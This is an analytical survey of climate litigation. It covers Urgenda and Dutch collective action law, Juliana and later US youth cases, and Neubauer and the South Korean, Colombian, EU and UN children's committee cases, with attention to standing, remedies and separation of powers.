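The IPCC's range of 25 to 40% applied to developed countries as a group, and no treaty made it binding on any of them. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands accepted both points and agreed that dividing up the world's emission cuts is in principle a job for politicians. But it held that judges may identify the minimum a country must do if states and scientists agree clearly enough on what that minimum is.

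The court found such agreement in a series of UN climate conferences that had endorsed the range since 2007. The Dutch government had itself treated the range as necessary until 2011. Because the Netherlands was a rich country with high emissions per person, the judges saw no reason for it to do less than the group. The government could still have defended a slower start by showing how it would catch up after 2020. It said only that there were "certainly possibilities", and much of the case depended on this failure to explain.

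The government's remaining argument was the separation of powers. It said that setting the pace of emission cuts requires weighing them against other interests, such as industry, healthcare and defence, which judges have no mandate to do. It added that the order could be carried out only through legislation, which Dutch courts may not require parliament to pass.

The court replied that judges may not dictate the content of a law but may order the state, like anyone else, to do what the law already requires. They may also set a goal and a date, provided they leave the choice of measures to the government and parliament. The Dutch Constitution instructs judges to apply the Convention, so in the court's view it was enforcing a legal limit on policy, not making policy.

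That distinction only partly answers the objection. A government that has to cut emissions by 25% within a year can choose between closing coal plants and taxing drivers, but it can no longer put other priorities ahead of that target. A better defence is that the order was modest, since the courts chose the lowest figure in the range and the government had already committed itself to much deeper cuts in later years.

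Van der Schyff (2020), in *The Urgenda Case in the Netherlands on Climate Change*, found gaps and inconsistencies in the legal grounds of the judgments. He thought the courts, which relied heavily on international law, should have paid more attention to the Dutch Constitution. The District Court had considered Article 21 of the Constitution, which requires the authorities to keep the country habitable, but thought it too open-ended to create a duty towards Urgenda.

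### What happened to Dutch emissions

The government met the target of cutting emissions to at least 25% below the 1990 level by the end of 2020, according to *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands*, a case report by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. Emissions rose again after the Covid-19 lockdowns, and the country no longer met the 25% mark in the following years, which the order did not cover.

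Ministers linked several measures to the case. They made the Hemweg coal plant close by the end of 2019 instead of in 2024, and in March 2020 they doubled that year's budget for green energy subsidies to €4 billion. International IDEA also credits the case with speeding up a climate law and a national climate agreement that were already in preparation. A cap on the output of coal plants applied only from 2022, too late to help meet the target.

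These measures probably explain only a small part of the result. In 2018 the official forecast for 2020 was already a cut of 23%, within a range of 19 to 27%, so on the central forecast the government needed only two more percentage points. Three years earlier the forecast had been about 17%, but most of the improvement came from a new calculation method. It raised the estimate of 1990 emissions, which made the same emissions in 2020 look like a larger cut.

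Mayer (2023) goes further in *The Contribution of Urgenda to the Mitigation of Climate Change*, arguing that the government's measures came too late and too hastily, had little to do with the country reaching its target, and probably caused a slight increase in global emissions over the long term. The government had warned the courts that increases elsewhere could offset a national cut. The European Union sets a joint cap on emissions from power plants and heavy industry, so if Dutch companies emit less, companies elsewhere may emit more. The Hague Court of Appeal rejected the argument because the government had not shown that other countries would offset the cut in full.

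### Stricter rules since 2020

A new Dutch law on collective actions, known as WAMCA, took effect on 1 January 2020, twelve days after the final judgment. Organisations can now claim damages for a group as well as ask for orders, but they have to meet stricter conditions. De Brauw (2019), a Dutch law firm, listed sufficient expertise, sound governance, adequate and transparent funding, and a non-profit basis. An organisation must also be sufficiently representative of the people it sues for, and the claim must have a close connection with the Netherlands.

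According to De Rechtspraak's official translation, *New Dutch legislation on collective actions*, a court may waive many of the law's new conditions when an organisation sues for an idealistic purpose and has very little money at stake. Urgenda, which asked for no compensation, fits that description. The waiver does not cover the required connection with the Netherlands, but a suit against the Dutch state over Dutch emissions should easily meet that requirement. According to The Legal 500, a guide to law firms, organisations can still bring claims in the general interest without a well-defined group behind them.

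Representativeness is the more likely obstacle. Bureau Clara Wichmann's *De Obstakels van de WAMCA voor Ideele Acties* (2024), a report on idealistic suits under the new law, warns that judges may confuse whether people's interests are similar with whether the organisation represents those people. This could make the test stricter than the law intends. Parliament, by contrast, passed a motion in 2023 complaining that courts did not examine representativeness closely enough and asking the government to consider extra requirements for idealistic organisations, according to Chambers' *Collective Redress and Class Actions* (2025). The government postponed the question until an evaluation of the law in 2025.

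So far the new rules have delayed cases more than they have excluded them. Clifford Chance's *Five years of the Dutch class action act* (2025) found no significant change in the number of cases in which judges turn claimants away, though judges now spend longer on admissibility before they reach the merits. Rijnhout, Arons and colleagues evaluated the act in *Vijf jaar WAMCA* (September 2025). According to a summary by Freshfields, another law firm, they thought the admissibility rules seemed to be working as intended, and found no suits that served purely commercial interests at the expense of the group.

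The law firm La Gro (2026) reports that the Dutch Supreme Court later confirmed, in a privacy case against Oracle and Salesforce, that appeal judges assess admissibility based on the situation when they rule. An organisation with too little support at the start could therefore still become representative by the time of the appeal. Greenpeace has already used the amended article to sue the state over the protection of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean.

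## Juliana and later youth cases in the United States, 2015 to 2026

In August 2015, seven weeks after Urgenda won its first judgment in The Hague, twenty-one children and young adults sued the US government in a federal court in Oregon. The other claimants were Earth Guardians, an environmental organisation, and "Future Generations", with the climate scientist James Hansen as guardian. The case became known as *Juliana v. United States*, after Kelsey Juliana, the first claimant listed.

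The US Constitution does not mention the environment, so the claimants relied mainly on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. The Supreme Court has read this guarantee to protect some rights that the text does not list, such as the right to marry. The claimants wanted to add a right to a "climate system capable of sustaining human life". Judge Ann Aiken accepted that such a right exists but limited it to freedom from climate change catastrophic enough to kill people, shorten lives, cause widespread property damage, threaten food supplies and dramatically alter the planet's ecosystem.

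The claimants accused the government of promoting fossil fuels as well as failing to restrain them. Among other things, it had authorised leases for 107 coal tracts and 95,000 oil and gas wells, put $14.8 billion into petroleum projects overseas and given tax breaks to buyers of inefficient cars. They asked the court to declare this conduct unconstitutional and to require a national plan to "phase out fossil fuel emissions and draw down excess atmospheric CO2". Their experts thought a stable climate required a carbon dioxide concentration of 350 parts per million, but by 2020 the concentration was above 410.

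The government tried several times to end the case before trial. In 2018 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to halt it because the request was premature, but called the breadth of the claims "striking". Aiken thought a trial would be more useful than an early appeal. She reluctantly allowed the appeal after the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, invited her to reconsider.

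### Injuries and causes that the judges accepted

In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), a Ninth Circuit panel voted two to one to send the case back to Aiken with instructions to dismiss it. Judge Andrew Hurwitz wrote for the majority. Because there had been no trial, the claimants only had to show a genuine dispute about the facts on each part of the standing test.

The *Juliana* plaintiffs met the injury requirement for standing. Jaime B. said that a water shortage had forced her to leave her home, separating her from relatives on the Navajo Reservation. Levi D. had evacuated his coastal home several times because of floods. The government objected that climate change affects everyone, but Judge Hurwitz followed *Massachusetts v. EPA* in holding that this did not rule out injury to the plaintiffs.

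A federal court needs only one claimant with standing, so the judges in *Juliana* never ruled on whether people not yet born, named in the case as Future Generations, could sue through James Hansen. The UN Human Rights Committee in the Port Hope case and the Hague Court of Appeal in *Urgenda* had avoided the question in the same way. A ruling for Future Generations would not have changed the outcome of *Juliana*, because the majority's objection to the remedy applied to every claimant.

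On causation, the government relied on an earlier Ninth Circuit case about five oil refineries in Washington State. The court had found the refineries' effect on the climate too small for scientists to detect, so the plaintiffs lacked standing. Hurwitz distinguished *Juliana* because its plaintiffs were challenging a range of policies going back more than fifty years. The United States had produced over 25% of the world's emissions between 1850 and 2012 and still produced about 15%. About a quarter of the fossil fuels extracted in the country came from federal land and waters, where companies need the government's permission to extract them. This was enough for a trial on whether federal policy had been a "substantial factor" in the injuries.

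### Why the majority thought a court could not help

The breadth of their claims helped the claimants on causation but hurt them on redressability. The majority considered separately whether an order would redress their injuries and whether a court had the power to make it.

Hurwitz doubted that an order would be effective, largely because of what the claimants' own experts had written. The experts did not show that ending federal support for fossil fuels would stop carbon dioxide from rising, and much of the problem came from emissions that were decades old or foreign. They thought real relief would take nearly complete decarbonisation, including reforestation, a very rapid expansion of renewable energy and hydrogen-powered aircraft. The claimants replied that partial improvement should be enough, as in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. The majority thought that case was different because the Supreme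 Court had relaxed its usual test there for a state enforcing a procedural right. The majority remained sceptical but did not rest its decision on this point.

The court dismissed the case because it found that it lacked the power to order the plan the claimants wanted. An effective plan would involve many policy choices, such as how much to spend on public transport and how quickly to move to renewable energy, which the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. The claimants said that a court could order a plan and let the government make those choices. Hurwitz replied that a judge would then have to decide whether the plan was good enough, and supervise it for decades. He saw no legal standard for judging the plan. He compared the problem to gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. In 2019 the Supreme Court had held that federal judges could not police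 gerrymandering, because the Constitution gave them no workable measure of how much was too much.

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands had rejected a similar objection in *Urgenda* four weeks earlier, but the order in that case was easier to defend. The Dutch courts had set a target for the country's emissions in a single year, and anyone could check compliance against national statistics. The American experts' figure of 350 parts per million is a concentration for the whole atmosphere, so a judge cannot tell from it how much the United States must cut its emissions, or by when.

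Many of the plaintiffs had been too young to vote when they sued. Hurwitz wrote that they had made a compelling case for action and should take it to the politicians or the voters.

### Judge Staton's dissent

Judge Josephine Staton agreed with her colleagues on injury and causation. She compared the government to one that sees an asteroid heading for Earth and shuts down the country's only defences, and thought a court could provide some remedy.

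Staton began by redefining the right, arguing that the case rested on a principle built into the Constitution, that the nation may not wilfully destroy itself. The text does not say so expressly, but it does not expressly give courts the power to strike down laws either. She argued that some rights deserve protection because other rights depend on them, as the Supreme Court has said of the right to vote, and that every constitutional right depends on the country's survival. She cited the Preamble, which promises the blessings of liberty to "our Posterity", and Abraham Lincoln's argument against secession, that no government had ever provided for its own termination.

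Staton called this the perpetuity principle and denied that it was an environmental right. She would have left ordinary pollution to elected politicians, even though it causes tens of thousands of premature deaths a year. Her principle applies only when the country faces a point of no return that the government has helped bring about.

This definition changes what counts as a remedy. No American court order can cure climate change, but if the injury is crossing a threshold beyond which the damage is irreversible, an order that delays the crossing has some value, and every cut in emissions matters more as the threshold gets closer. Staton treated the floods and droughts the claimants had already suffered as the start of a much larger injury. She also read *Massachusetts v. EPA* as holding that slowing climate change is enough. Massachusetts's status as a state might affect whether it could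 sue, but she did not see how it made a cut in emissions any more effective.

Staton presumed that judges can remedy violations of the Constitution, and put the burden on the government to justify an exception. The recognised exception is for political questions, which the Supreme Court defined in 1962 by listing six factors. She thought the majority had relied on only one of them, the lack of a manageable standard, and that scientists could supply one by identifying the level of emissions that would irreparably damage the country. She distinguished the gerrymandering case because nobody there could say how much partisanship was too much, and because the Constitution gives state legislatures the power to draw districts.

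She did not accept that the task was too big. Federal judges had spent decades desegregating schools, which meant reviewing thousands of local policies, and had ordered California to overhaul its prisons. A judge could also grant less than the claimants wanted. Before a trial, the claimants only had to show that some meaningful relief was possible.

Her final argument was that courts cannot correct an injustice once the damage is irreversible. The Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools ninety-one years after the Emancipation Proclamation. She thought that was too long, but courts could still correct that injustice.

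The majority objected that Staton's version of the right would create a new standing problem, because the end of the Republic would harm every citizen equally and nobody would have the particular injury that the test requires. The objection is not decisive for these claimants. Jaime B. had left her home, and that injury did not depend on how the judges described the right. In *Duke Power*, warmer lakes were enough of an injury to challenge a cap on accident liability. The objection would be much harder to answer for someone who could point only to a future national catastrophe.

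Staton's standard might let a court find that the government was violating the right, but not decide how fast it had to act, because the atmosphere had passed 350 parts per million decades earlier. Her comparison with schools is persuasive on whether judges can supervise a long reform. It is less helpful on whether the reform would work, because a school board controls its own schools, while the US government controls only part of what enters the atmosphere.

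### A declaration with no order behind it

After losing in 2020, the claimants dropped their request for a plan and asked only for a declaration, a judgment that states what the law is without ordering anyone to act. Aiken accepted the amended complaint, but in May 2024 three Ninth Circuit judges again ordered the case dismissed, relying partly on the 2020 opinion.

Judges commonly issue declarations, for example that a lease does not permit a rent increase. The landlord will usually give up because he knows the tenant could go back to court for an order. In 2020 Judge Hurwitz thought a declaration would benefit the young claimants psychologically but was unlikely to relieve their injuries without further court action. They were in a worse position than the tenant because Hurwitz also held in the same opinion that a court could not make the order they would need next.

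In December 2024, the claimants asked the Supreme Court whether people injured by government policies must also show that officials would respond to a declaration by remedying the injury (SCOTUSblog, *Juliana v. United States*, 2025). According to Clark's *Last gasp for kids climate case after Supreme Court rejects death penalty* (2025), they relied on a 2021 decision that had allowed a case to proceed even though the available relief was mostly symbolic. The government answered that it was "far too speculative and open-ended" to assume that a declaration would lead to a national climate plan.

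In November 2024 the Supreme Court declined to order the Ninth Circuit to reverse its decision in Juliana, and on 24 March 2025 it refused, without giving reasons, to hear the case. The Justice Department (2025) said that it had defended the case under three administrations. The claimants never got a trial in almost ten years of litigation. The Supreme Court's refusal set no precedent, so the question about declarations remained open for courts elsewhere in the country.

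The claimants had tried to tie their petition to *Gutierrez v. Saenz*, a Texas death penalty case that the Supreme Court decided later in 2025. A prosecutor had refused a prisoner's request for DNA tests on evidence. The Court held that the prisoner could seek a declaration that the Texas law behind the refusal was unconstitutional, even though the prosecutor might later refuse for another reason. Climate claimants could argue that they too should only have to remove one legal obstacle.

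Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *G.B. v. USEPA*, rejected that argument for the Ninth Circuit. Eighteen young Californians had sued the EPA over discounting, the practice of counting future costs and benefits for less than present ones. Federal guidance generally recommends a rate of 2% a year. At that rate, a benefit worth $1 million in fifty years' time counts today as

$1,000,000 ÷ 1.02^50 ≈ $372,000.

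The claimants said discounting favoured adults over children and led to weaker limits on emissions. Smith found no sign that officials meant to discriminate, and observed that children are also consumers today. He noted that the claimants and their experts sometimes treated "future generations" and living children as one group, and said he knew of no authority for doing so in a discrimination claim.

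The government conceded that climate change had injured at least one claimant, but Smith thought the injury too remote from the guidance on discounting. He listed six steps between the guidance and the injury and found the first three speculative: that the EPA would consider a new rule on greenhouse gases, apply a discount rate, and rely on the result. The Trump administration had told agencies to consider these emissions as little as the law allowed, so Smith could not assume there would be a new rule. On this reasoning, a government's method of weighing emissions is harder to challenge when it intends to do less about them.

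Smith wrote that a declaration would only raise the question "now what?" In *Gutierrez*, a declaration would have removed the one reason a particular official had given for refusing a particular man's request, whereas here it would condemn non-binding guidance that the EPA might never use.

The argument for declarations is strongest when officials would know how to comply. For example, a prosecutor who learns that his reason is unlawful can reconsider the request. If a court declared that fifty years of energy policy has violated a right to a stable climate, however, officials still would not know which lease to cancel. That weakens the case for a declaration in *Juliana*, but it should not count against one aimed at a specific decision.

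### Winning in Montana

Our Children's Trust, the non-profit law firm behind *Juliana*, had more success in state courts. In *Held v. Montana*, Rikki Held and other young people challenged a state law that stopped regulators from considering climate effects when reviewing fossil fuel projects. Montana's constitution expressly guarantees a clean and healthful environment. The case went to trial in June 2023, and the claimants won. The Montana Supreme Court upheld the result in December 2024. The court affirmed that the constitutional right includes a stable climate system, according to *Youth Launch New Legal Challenge Against Trump's EPA* (Drugmand, 2026).

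The remedy was much simpler than in *Juliana* because the judges could strike down the restriction without designing an energy policy or setting an emissions target. This also limited the victory, since regulators who consider the climate may still approve a coal mine.

In 2024 the same firm settled a case against Hawaii's transport department. Clark reports that the state agreed to work towards removing carbon emissions from its transport system. A government can evidently agree to the kind of broad plan that federal judges say they cannot impose.

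### Three presidential orders

In early 2025 President Donald Trump signed three executive orders to increase oil, gas and coal production. Twenty-two young people sued in a federal court in Montana. The lead plaintiff, Eva Lighthiser, had also been a plaintiff in *Held*. They asked the judge to bar the government from carrying out the three orders and, having learned from *Juliana*, did not ask for a plan.

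Judge Dana Christensen heard two days of evidence in September 2025. According to a press release cited in the ABA Journal's *Federal judge's decision tossing youths' climate lawsuit had 'silver lining'*, this was the first time young claimants in a climate case had testified live in federal court. The government called no witnesses.

In *Lighthiser v. Trump*, Judge Christensen of the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana accepted the plaintiffs' claimed injuries. Joseph Lee had asthma, and wildfire smoke threatened his health. Avery McRae had evacuated from three hurricanes in Florida within a year. Three other plaintiffs lived near the route of trains from a Montana coal mine. Under one of the challenged executive orders, the government had allowed the mine to produce coal for another 16 years.

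An expert for the claimants estimated that the orders would add 205 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year by 2027 and 510 million by 2035. The government replied that the 2027 figure was less than 1% of the world's energy emissions, which exceed 37 billion tonnes. The share is about 0.55%, several times the share at stake in *Urgenda*. Christensen thought the increase was large enough to establish causation and that stopping it would probably help the claimants. The Supreme Court had recently said that even one extra dollar of revenue would be enough of a remedy for fuel producers challenging emissions rules, and he reasoned that avoiding 205 million tonnes should be enough too.

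Christensen still dismissed the case in October 2025, because he thought *Juliana* required it. To enforce the ban, he would have had to examine every federal action on climate since 20 January 2025 and decide whether it carried out one of Trump's orders. Some documents in evidence did not mention the orders, and others cited several legal grounds. He wrote that he would welcome the case back if the Ninth Circuit disagreed with his reading.

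The Ninth Circuit's unpublished ruling in *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2 June 2026), which does not set a precedent, was stricter than Judge Christensen's. The three judges did not decide whether the claimants had been injured, and they rejected his view of causation. Citing *Clapper*, they wrote that agencies might have made the same decisions for other reasons and that nobody could predict what the agencies would do next. Public Justice, a legal advocacy group on the claimants' side, complained that the court had ignored Christensen's findings about the harm to children.

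The judges agreed with Christensen about the remedy, since the order would put a single trial court in charge of national energy policy. They again held that a declaration alone would not help. They also criticised the claimants for attacking hundreds of agency actions in one lawsuit when Congress had set up procedures for challenging such actions individually. The Ninth Circuit had been more sympathetic on this point in *Juliana*, where it recognised that those procedures cover only separate decisions and let people challenge the combined effect of many policies without using those procedures.

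The claimants asked the full court to rehear the case, but it refused on 10 August. None of its active judges wanted a rehearing, according to Clark's *Appeals court rejects youth-led challenge of Trump energy orders* (2026).

### Why the same people won and lost

Rikki Held and Eva Lighthiser were plaintiffs in both the Montana case and the failed suit against Trump. Their ages and the climate they lived in had barely changed between the two cases, so a lack of injured plaintiffs cannot explain why they won in state court and lost in federal court. The judges in *Juliana* also accepted that identifiable people were already suffering harm.

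The difference in wording between the Montana and federal constitutions is a more plausible explanation, but it was not the stated reason for the federal defeats. The *Juliana* majority assumed for the sake of argument that a right to a stable climate existed and dismissed the case anyway. The wording may still have mattered indirectly, because a federal judge has to infer the right and then find a standard for enforcing it, without the explicit environmental clause that a Montana judge can cite.

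Being in state court probably also helped the *Held* plaintiffs, because Article III of the US Constitution does not bind state courts, which can set their own rules on standing. Under stricter rules, a judge in *Held* could have followed the reasoning in *G.B.* and called it speculative that regulators who considered the climate would reject any particular project. That outcome is only a possibility, since federal courts relax the standing test for some procedural rights.

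The size of the remedy also differed greatly, from one state law in *Held* to national energy policy in *Juliana*. Because the text, the courts and the remedy all differed, these cases cannot show which difference decided the outcome. A new federal case may show this, because it changes mainly the remedy.

On 16 November 2026, twenty-one claimants aged between 1 and 27, again including Held and Lighthiser, asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn the EPA's repeal of most of a 2024 rule that limited carbon emissions from existing coal plants and new gas plants. Drugmand explains that the lawyers challenged a single action by a single agency to avoid the Ninth Circuit's objections. The judges could cancel the repeal without writing or supervising an energy plan.

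The narrower case carries the opposite risk, that one decision may contribute too little to anyone's injury, as with the five refineries in Washington State. But power plants are a much larger source, producing about a quarter of American greenhouse gas emissions. Our Children's Trust says that the repeal will add more carbon dioxide each year than California or Australia emits from all its energy use.

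The government may also argue that a victory would not last. The EPA has proposed withdrawing the scientific finding on which its climate rules for power plants depend. Withdrawing it would remove the remaining limits under the Clean Air Act. The claimants could cite *Gutierrez* in response, where a prisoner could challenge the reason given for a decision even though an official might later find another reason for the same decision.

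## Courts that found a present injury in future burdens, 2018 to 2024

Some of the young Americans in *Juliana* had already left their homes because of floods or water shortages. In Germany, people won a climate case without proving that kind of injury. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that lenient emissions targets would lead to severe restrictions on the complainants after 2030, and held that this prospect already affected their rights.

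### A budget that one generation can spend

The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021*, usually called *Neubauer v. Germany* after the climate activist Luisa Neubauer, decided four constitutional complaints together. The complainants were two environmental associations, fifteen people from Bangladesh and Nepal, and German adults and children, some of whom lived on islands or near the coast. They challenged the Federal Climate Change Act of December 2019, which required Germany to cut its emissions to at least 55% below the 1990 level by 2030 and set annual limits up to that year. For later years, it only required the government to set further limits in 2025. The long-term goal was net-zero emissions by 2050.

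The complainants relied mainly on the state's duty to protect life, health and property, but the court rejected that claim. It intervenes only if the legislature has done nothing, has chosen measures that plainly cannot work, or has fallen far short of the goal. Germany had joined the Paris Agreement and set targets, and it could also protect people by adapting to a warmer climate.

They won on their freedoms, although only one of the four complaints had explicitly made the argument in those terms. The German constitution protects particular freedoms and also a general freedom to act as one likes. The court reasoned as follows:

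1. Warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and nobody yet knows how to remove it on a large scale. Any temperature limit therefore leaves a fixed carbon budget.
2. Article 20a of the constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life. Parliament had made that duty specific by adopting the Paris target of well below 2°C and preferably 1.5°C.
3. Nearly everything people do causes some emissions. As the budget runs out, Article 20a will require the state to restrict these activities more and more severely.
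4. Every tonne that the law allows before 2030 therefore makes the later restrictions harsher.
5. Nobody can take the emissions back, so a complaint in 2031 might come too late.

Suppose a country can emit 100 more units of carbon dioxide and currently emits 10 a year. If it starts now and cuts by the same amount each year until it reaches zero, the time *T* it has is given by

10 × *T* ÷ 2 = 100, so *T* = 20 years.

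If it carries on unchanged for eight years, it uses 80 units and has 20 left. Then

10 × *T* ÷ 2 = 20, so *T* = 4 years.

If a country plans to cut its emissions evenly to net zero over 20 years, but instead holds them level for the first eight, it can keep the same total only by finishing the cuts in four years, five times as fast as planned. A girl who is 15 at the start will be 23 when the cuts begin, and will have to live without net emissions by the age of 27 instead of 35. Because total emissions are the same, the warming is about the same too. Her complaint is about how little time she has to adjust.

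Germany's carbon budget was nearly as tight. The government's environmental advisory council had calculated that the country could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020, for a two-in-three chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C. This was 1.1% of the world's remaining budget, matching Germany's share of the world's population. The Act allowed about 7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases by 2030, of which roughly 88%, or 6.2 billion tonnes, would be carbon dioxide. That left about half a billion tonnes for after 2030, which the court thought would barely last another year.

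### Which complainants the law already affected

A person can bring a constitutional complaint in Germany only if the law she challenges affects her presently, individually and directly. The Bundesverfassungsgericht found this requirement met, even though a future law would impose the actual restrictions, because the risk of those restrictions was built into the current limits and could soon become irreversible.

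The judges said that each person could be affected in her own rights even though the future burdens would fall on almost everyone in Germany. A complainant generally need not be affected differently from other people, so the complaint was not an actio popularis, a suit brought on behalf of the public. Under this reasoning, the claimant must still be identifiable.

The court held that unborn people have no individual rights under the German constitution. The state has a duty to protect future generations, but nobody can bring a complaint in their name. This did not defeat the individual complaints, because the complainants were alive and many of them would be young adults in the 2030s. The two associations, which appeared as "advocates of nature", were less successful than Urgenda had been in the Netherlands. The court dismissed their complaint because German law gives associations no standing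 of that kind.

The complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal had standing to argue that Germany should protect them from climate change, because the judges thought such a duty was conceivable. They lost on the merits, partly because Germany could not build dykes or improve irrigation in their countries. Although they were the most exposed to the physical damage, they could not use the argument about freedom that won the case, because German restrictions would never apply to them.

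### Whether the burden was too speculative

The German government thought the budget estimates too uncertain to support any conclusions. The uncertainties were large. The IPCC estimated that the world could emit 420 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2018 and still have a two-in-three chance of staying within 1.5°C, but uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions could raise or lower that figure by 400 billion tonnes. The budget could also have been divided by something other than population, and new technology might one day remove carbon dioxide from the air.

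The Bundesverfassungsgericht replied that the true budget could as easily be smaller as larger. It would not strike down the 2030 target because of such an uncertain figure, even though the permitted emissions would use up nearly all of the estimated budget. But the same uncertainty created a serious risk of harsh restrictions later, which the legislature had to reduce. The judges required only "sufficiently reliable" indications of serious or irreversible harm. The IPCC's review process provided these, whereas the woman who had complained to the same court about the Large Hadron Collider had nothing comparable.

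Parliament therefore had until the end of 2022 to specify how Germany would set its targets for the years after 2030, early enough and in enough detail for people and companies to prepare. This remedy suits the uncertainty because a plan is useful whether the budget turns out to be large or small.

The argument is weaker in assuming that later politicians will keep the country within its budget. If they don't, the complainants would keep their freedom to drive petrol cars but suffer more warming. The court answered that the constitution forbids the state to let climate change continue without limit. It also accepted that climate protection does not take absolute priority over other interests, so the future restrictions were likely but not certain. In a country with no binding duty to limit warming, it would be much harder to show that today's emissions take away anyone's future freedom.

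The court also rejected the argument based on Germany's 2% share of the world's emissions, citing *Urgenda* and *Juliana*. It added that a country which depends on others to cut their emissions should avoid giving them a reason to stop.

Parliament amended the Act within months. It raised the 2030 target to 65% and brought climate neutrality forward to 2045, which was more than the judges had required. In *Engels v. Germany*, young people later challenged the amended law in Strasbourg as too weak. International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)* reports that a later government reversed parts of the amendment, and that Neubauer, two environmental organisations and about 55,000 other people have sued again.

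### Nineteen missing years in South Korea

South Korea's law had a similar gap. It required an emissions cut of at least 35% from the 2018 level by 2030, which a presidential decree raised to 40%, and aimed for carbon neutrality by 2050, but it set no figures for 2031 to 2049. JURIST's *South Korea's Constitutional Court mandates concrete carbon-reduction targets through 2049* reports 255 claimants, many of them children or teenagers, in four cases that the court joined. Members of a youth organisation had brought the first case in 2020. In another, the claimants were children aged ten or under and a foetus. The foetus had been born and named by the time of the judgment, and the judges corrected the record.

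In *Case No. 2020HunMa389* (2024), the Constitutional Court of Korea asked whether the state had provided at least a minimum of appropriate and effective protection. It did not examine what each claimant would suffer. Korea's constitution expressly guarantees the right to a healthy environment, and the court considered the claims about life, freedom and equality as part of that right.

The 2030 target passed this test. No international formula determines Korea's fair share of emission cuts, and a straight line from the 2018 level to zero in 2050 would require a cut of only 37.5% by 2030. The government's figure of 40% was somewhat inflated, however, because it counted all emissions in 2018 but subtracted the carbon absorbed by forests and other means in 2030. Subtracting absorbed carbon in both years gives a cut of about 36%. Four of the nine justices thought the difference too small to matter,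 which was enough to uphold the target because a constitutional complaint needs six votes to succeed.

The court ruled against the lack of targets for the missing years because it found that the law shifted an excessive burden to the future. The government had to review its targets every five years, but the judges feared that it would give way to short-term economic pressure each time. Korea had been setting targets since 2009, but its emissions still rose until 2018. The judges held that parliament itself must set at least rough figures for the missing years.

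The Korean judges also thought courts should be stricter than usual in climate cases, since future generations have little say in elections. They quoted a 12-year-old claimant who said that suing was the only action open to her because she could not vote, and they regarded the children's lack of a vote as a reason for the court to act. In *Juliana*, by contrast, Judge Hurwitz had advised the claimants to take their case to the voters.

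The Constitutional Court of Korea gave parliament until 28 February 2026 to amend the law. International IDEA's *Do-Hyun Kim et al v South Korea (Constitutional Court, 2024)* still listed the case as in progress on 1 November 2026.

### Rights for future generations in Colombia

Colombia's Supreme Court had gone further in April 2018, holding that future generations have rights, an idea familiar from *Minors Oposa* in the Philippines, and that the Colombian Amazon has rights of its own. Twenty-five children and young adults had sued over the clearing of the Amazon rainforest, using a fast procedure for protecting individual constitutional rights.

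The judges gave the government four months to draw up a plan against deforestation and five months to agree an "intergenerational pact" for the forest with the claimants and others. The government missed both deadlines. A year after the ruling, the claimants' lawyers told the courts that the government had not complied, and the pact remained unfinished for years. Deforestation later fell sharply and then rose again. The fall is hard to attribute to the ruling because armed groups control much of the forest and influence how much of it people clear.

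The German order was much easier to carry out than the Colombian one because parliament could comply by passing a law. Compliance in Colombia depended on dozens of authorities and on land that the state barely controlled, and the Colombian ruling's broader statement of rights did not help with that.

### The EU court's closed door

The day after the German order, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, dismissed a challenge to EU-wide climate targets in *Carvalho and Others v Parliament and Council* (2021). The claimants were 36 people from farming and tourism families in five EU countries, Kenya and Fiji, and an association of young Sámi, an indigenous people of northern Europe. EU law aimed to cut emissions by 40% from the 1990 level by 2030, and the claimants wanted a cut of at least 50% to 60%.

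Under the EU treaties, a person can directly challenge a law of this kind only if it is of "direct and individual concern" to them. The leading case, *Plaumann* (1963), involved a German importer of clementines. *The End of Plaumann in Climate Litigation* quotes its test, which requires a measure to affect claimants because of "certain attributes which are peculiar to them" or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else. The importer failed the test because anyone could start importing clementines.

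The families argued that climate change affected each of them differently, since some faced drought and others floods, heatwaves or melting snow. They also argued that a fundamental right belongs to each person individually, however many others hold it. The lower EU court had answered that climate change affects everybody in one way or another, and that accepting these differences would create standing "for all". The Court of Justice agreed with the lower court and, according to MLex's *Citizens' challenge against EU 2018 climate rules dismissed by top EU court* (2021), said that claiming a breach of fundamental rights is not enough to make an action admissible.

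The result is an extreme example of how standing rules work worst for the most widespread harms. Perhaps nobody can sue over an EU measure that endangers the whole population, although three named companies could all sue over one that ruined them. Brown (2022), in *The Plaumann Problem*, argues that the *Plaumann* rule effectively prevents judges from reviewing EU climate policy.

The court argues that the treaty itself limits who may sue, and that judges cannot interpret the limit so generously that it disappears. People can also challenge a national measure in a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice whether the EU law behind it is valid. This indirect route is awkward for someone who thinks an EU target is too weak, since there may be no suitable national measure to challenge. The treaty does require "individual concern", but judges developed the strict reading of that phrase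 and could relax it without ignoring the text.

When the Bundesverfassungsgericht held that complainants need not be affected differently from everyone else, it expressly contrasted this rule with the EU's and cited the lower EU court's decision in *Carvalho*.

### Children and islanders before UN committees

Claimants before two UN committees relied much more on harm that had already begun. The Committee on the Rights of the Child hears complaints under the UN's children's rights convention. In 2019, sixteen children from twelve countries, including the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg, filed a complaint with it against Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey.

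The Committee on the Rights of the Child's *Decision adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol to the Convention* (2021), in the *Sacchi* case against Argentina, sets out the petitioners' evidence. Smoke from a Californian wildfire had sent Alexandria Villaseñor to hospital with asthma. Deborah Adegbile in Lagos said she caught malaria several times a year. Ranton Anjain had caught dengue in the Marshall Islands, and indigenous children described threats to the hunting and fishing their families lived on. Chiara Sacchi, the only Argentine, reported power cuts, a windstorm and hailstones the size of golf balls.

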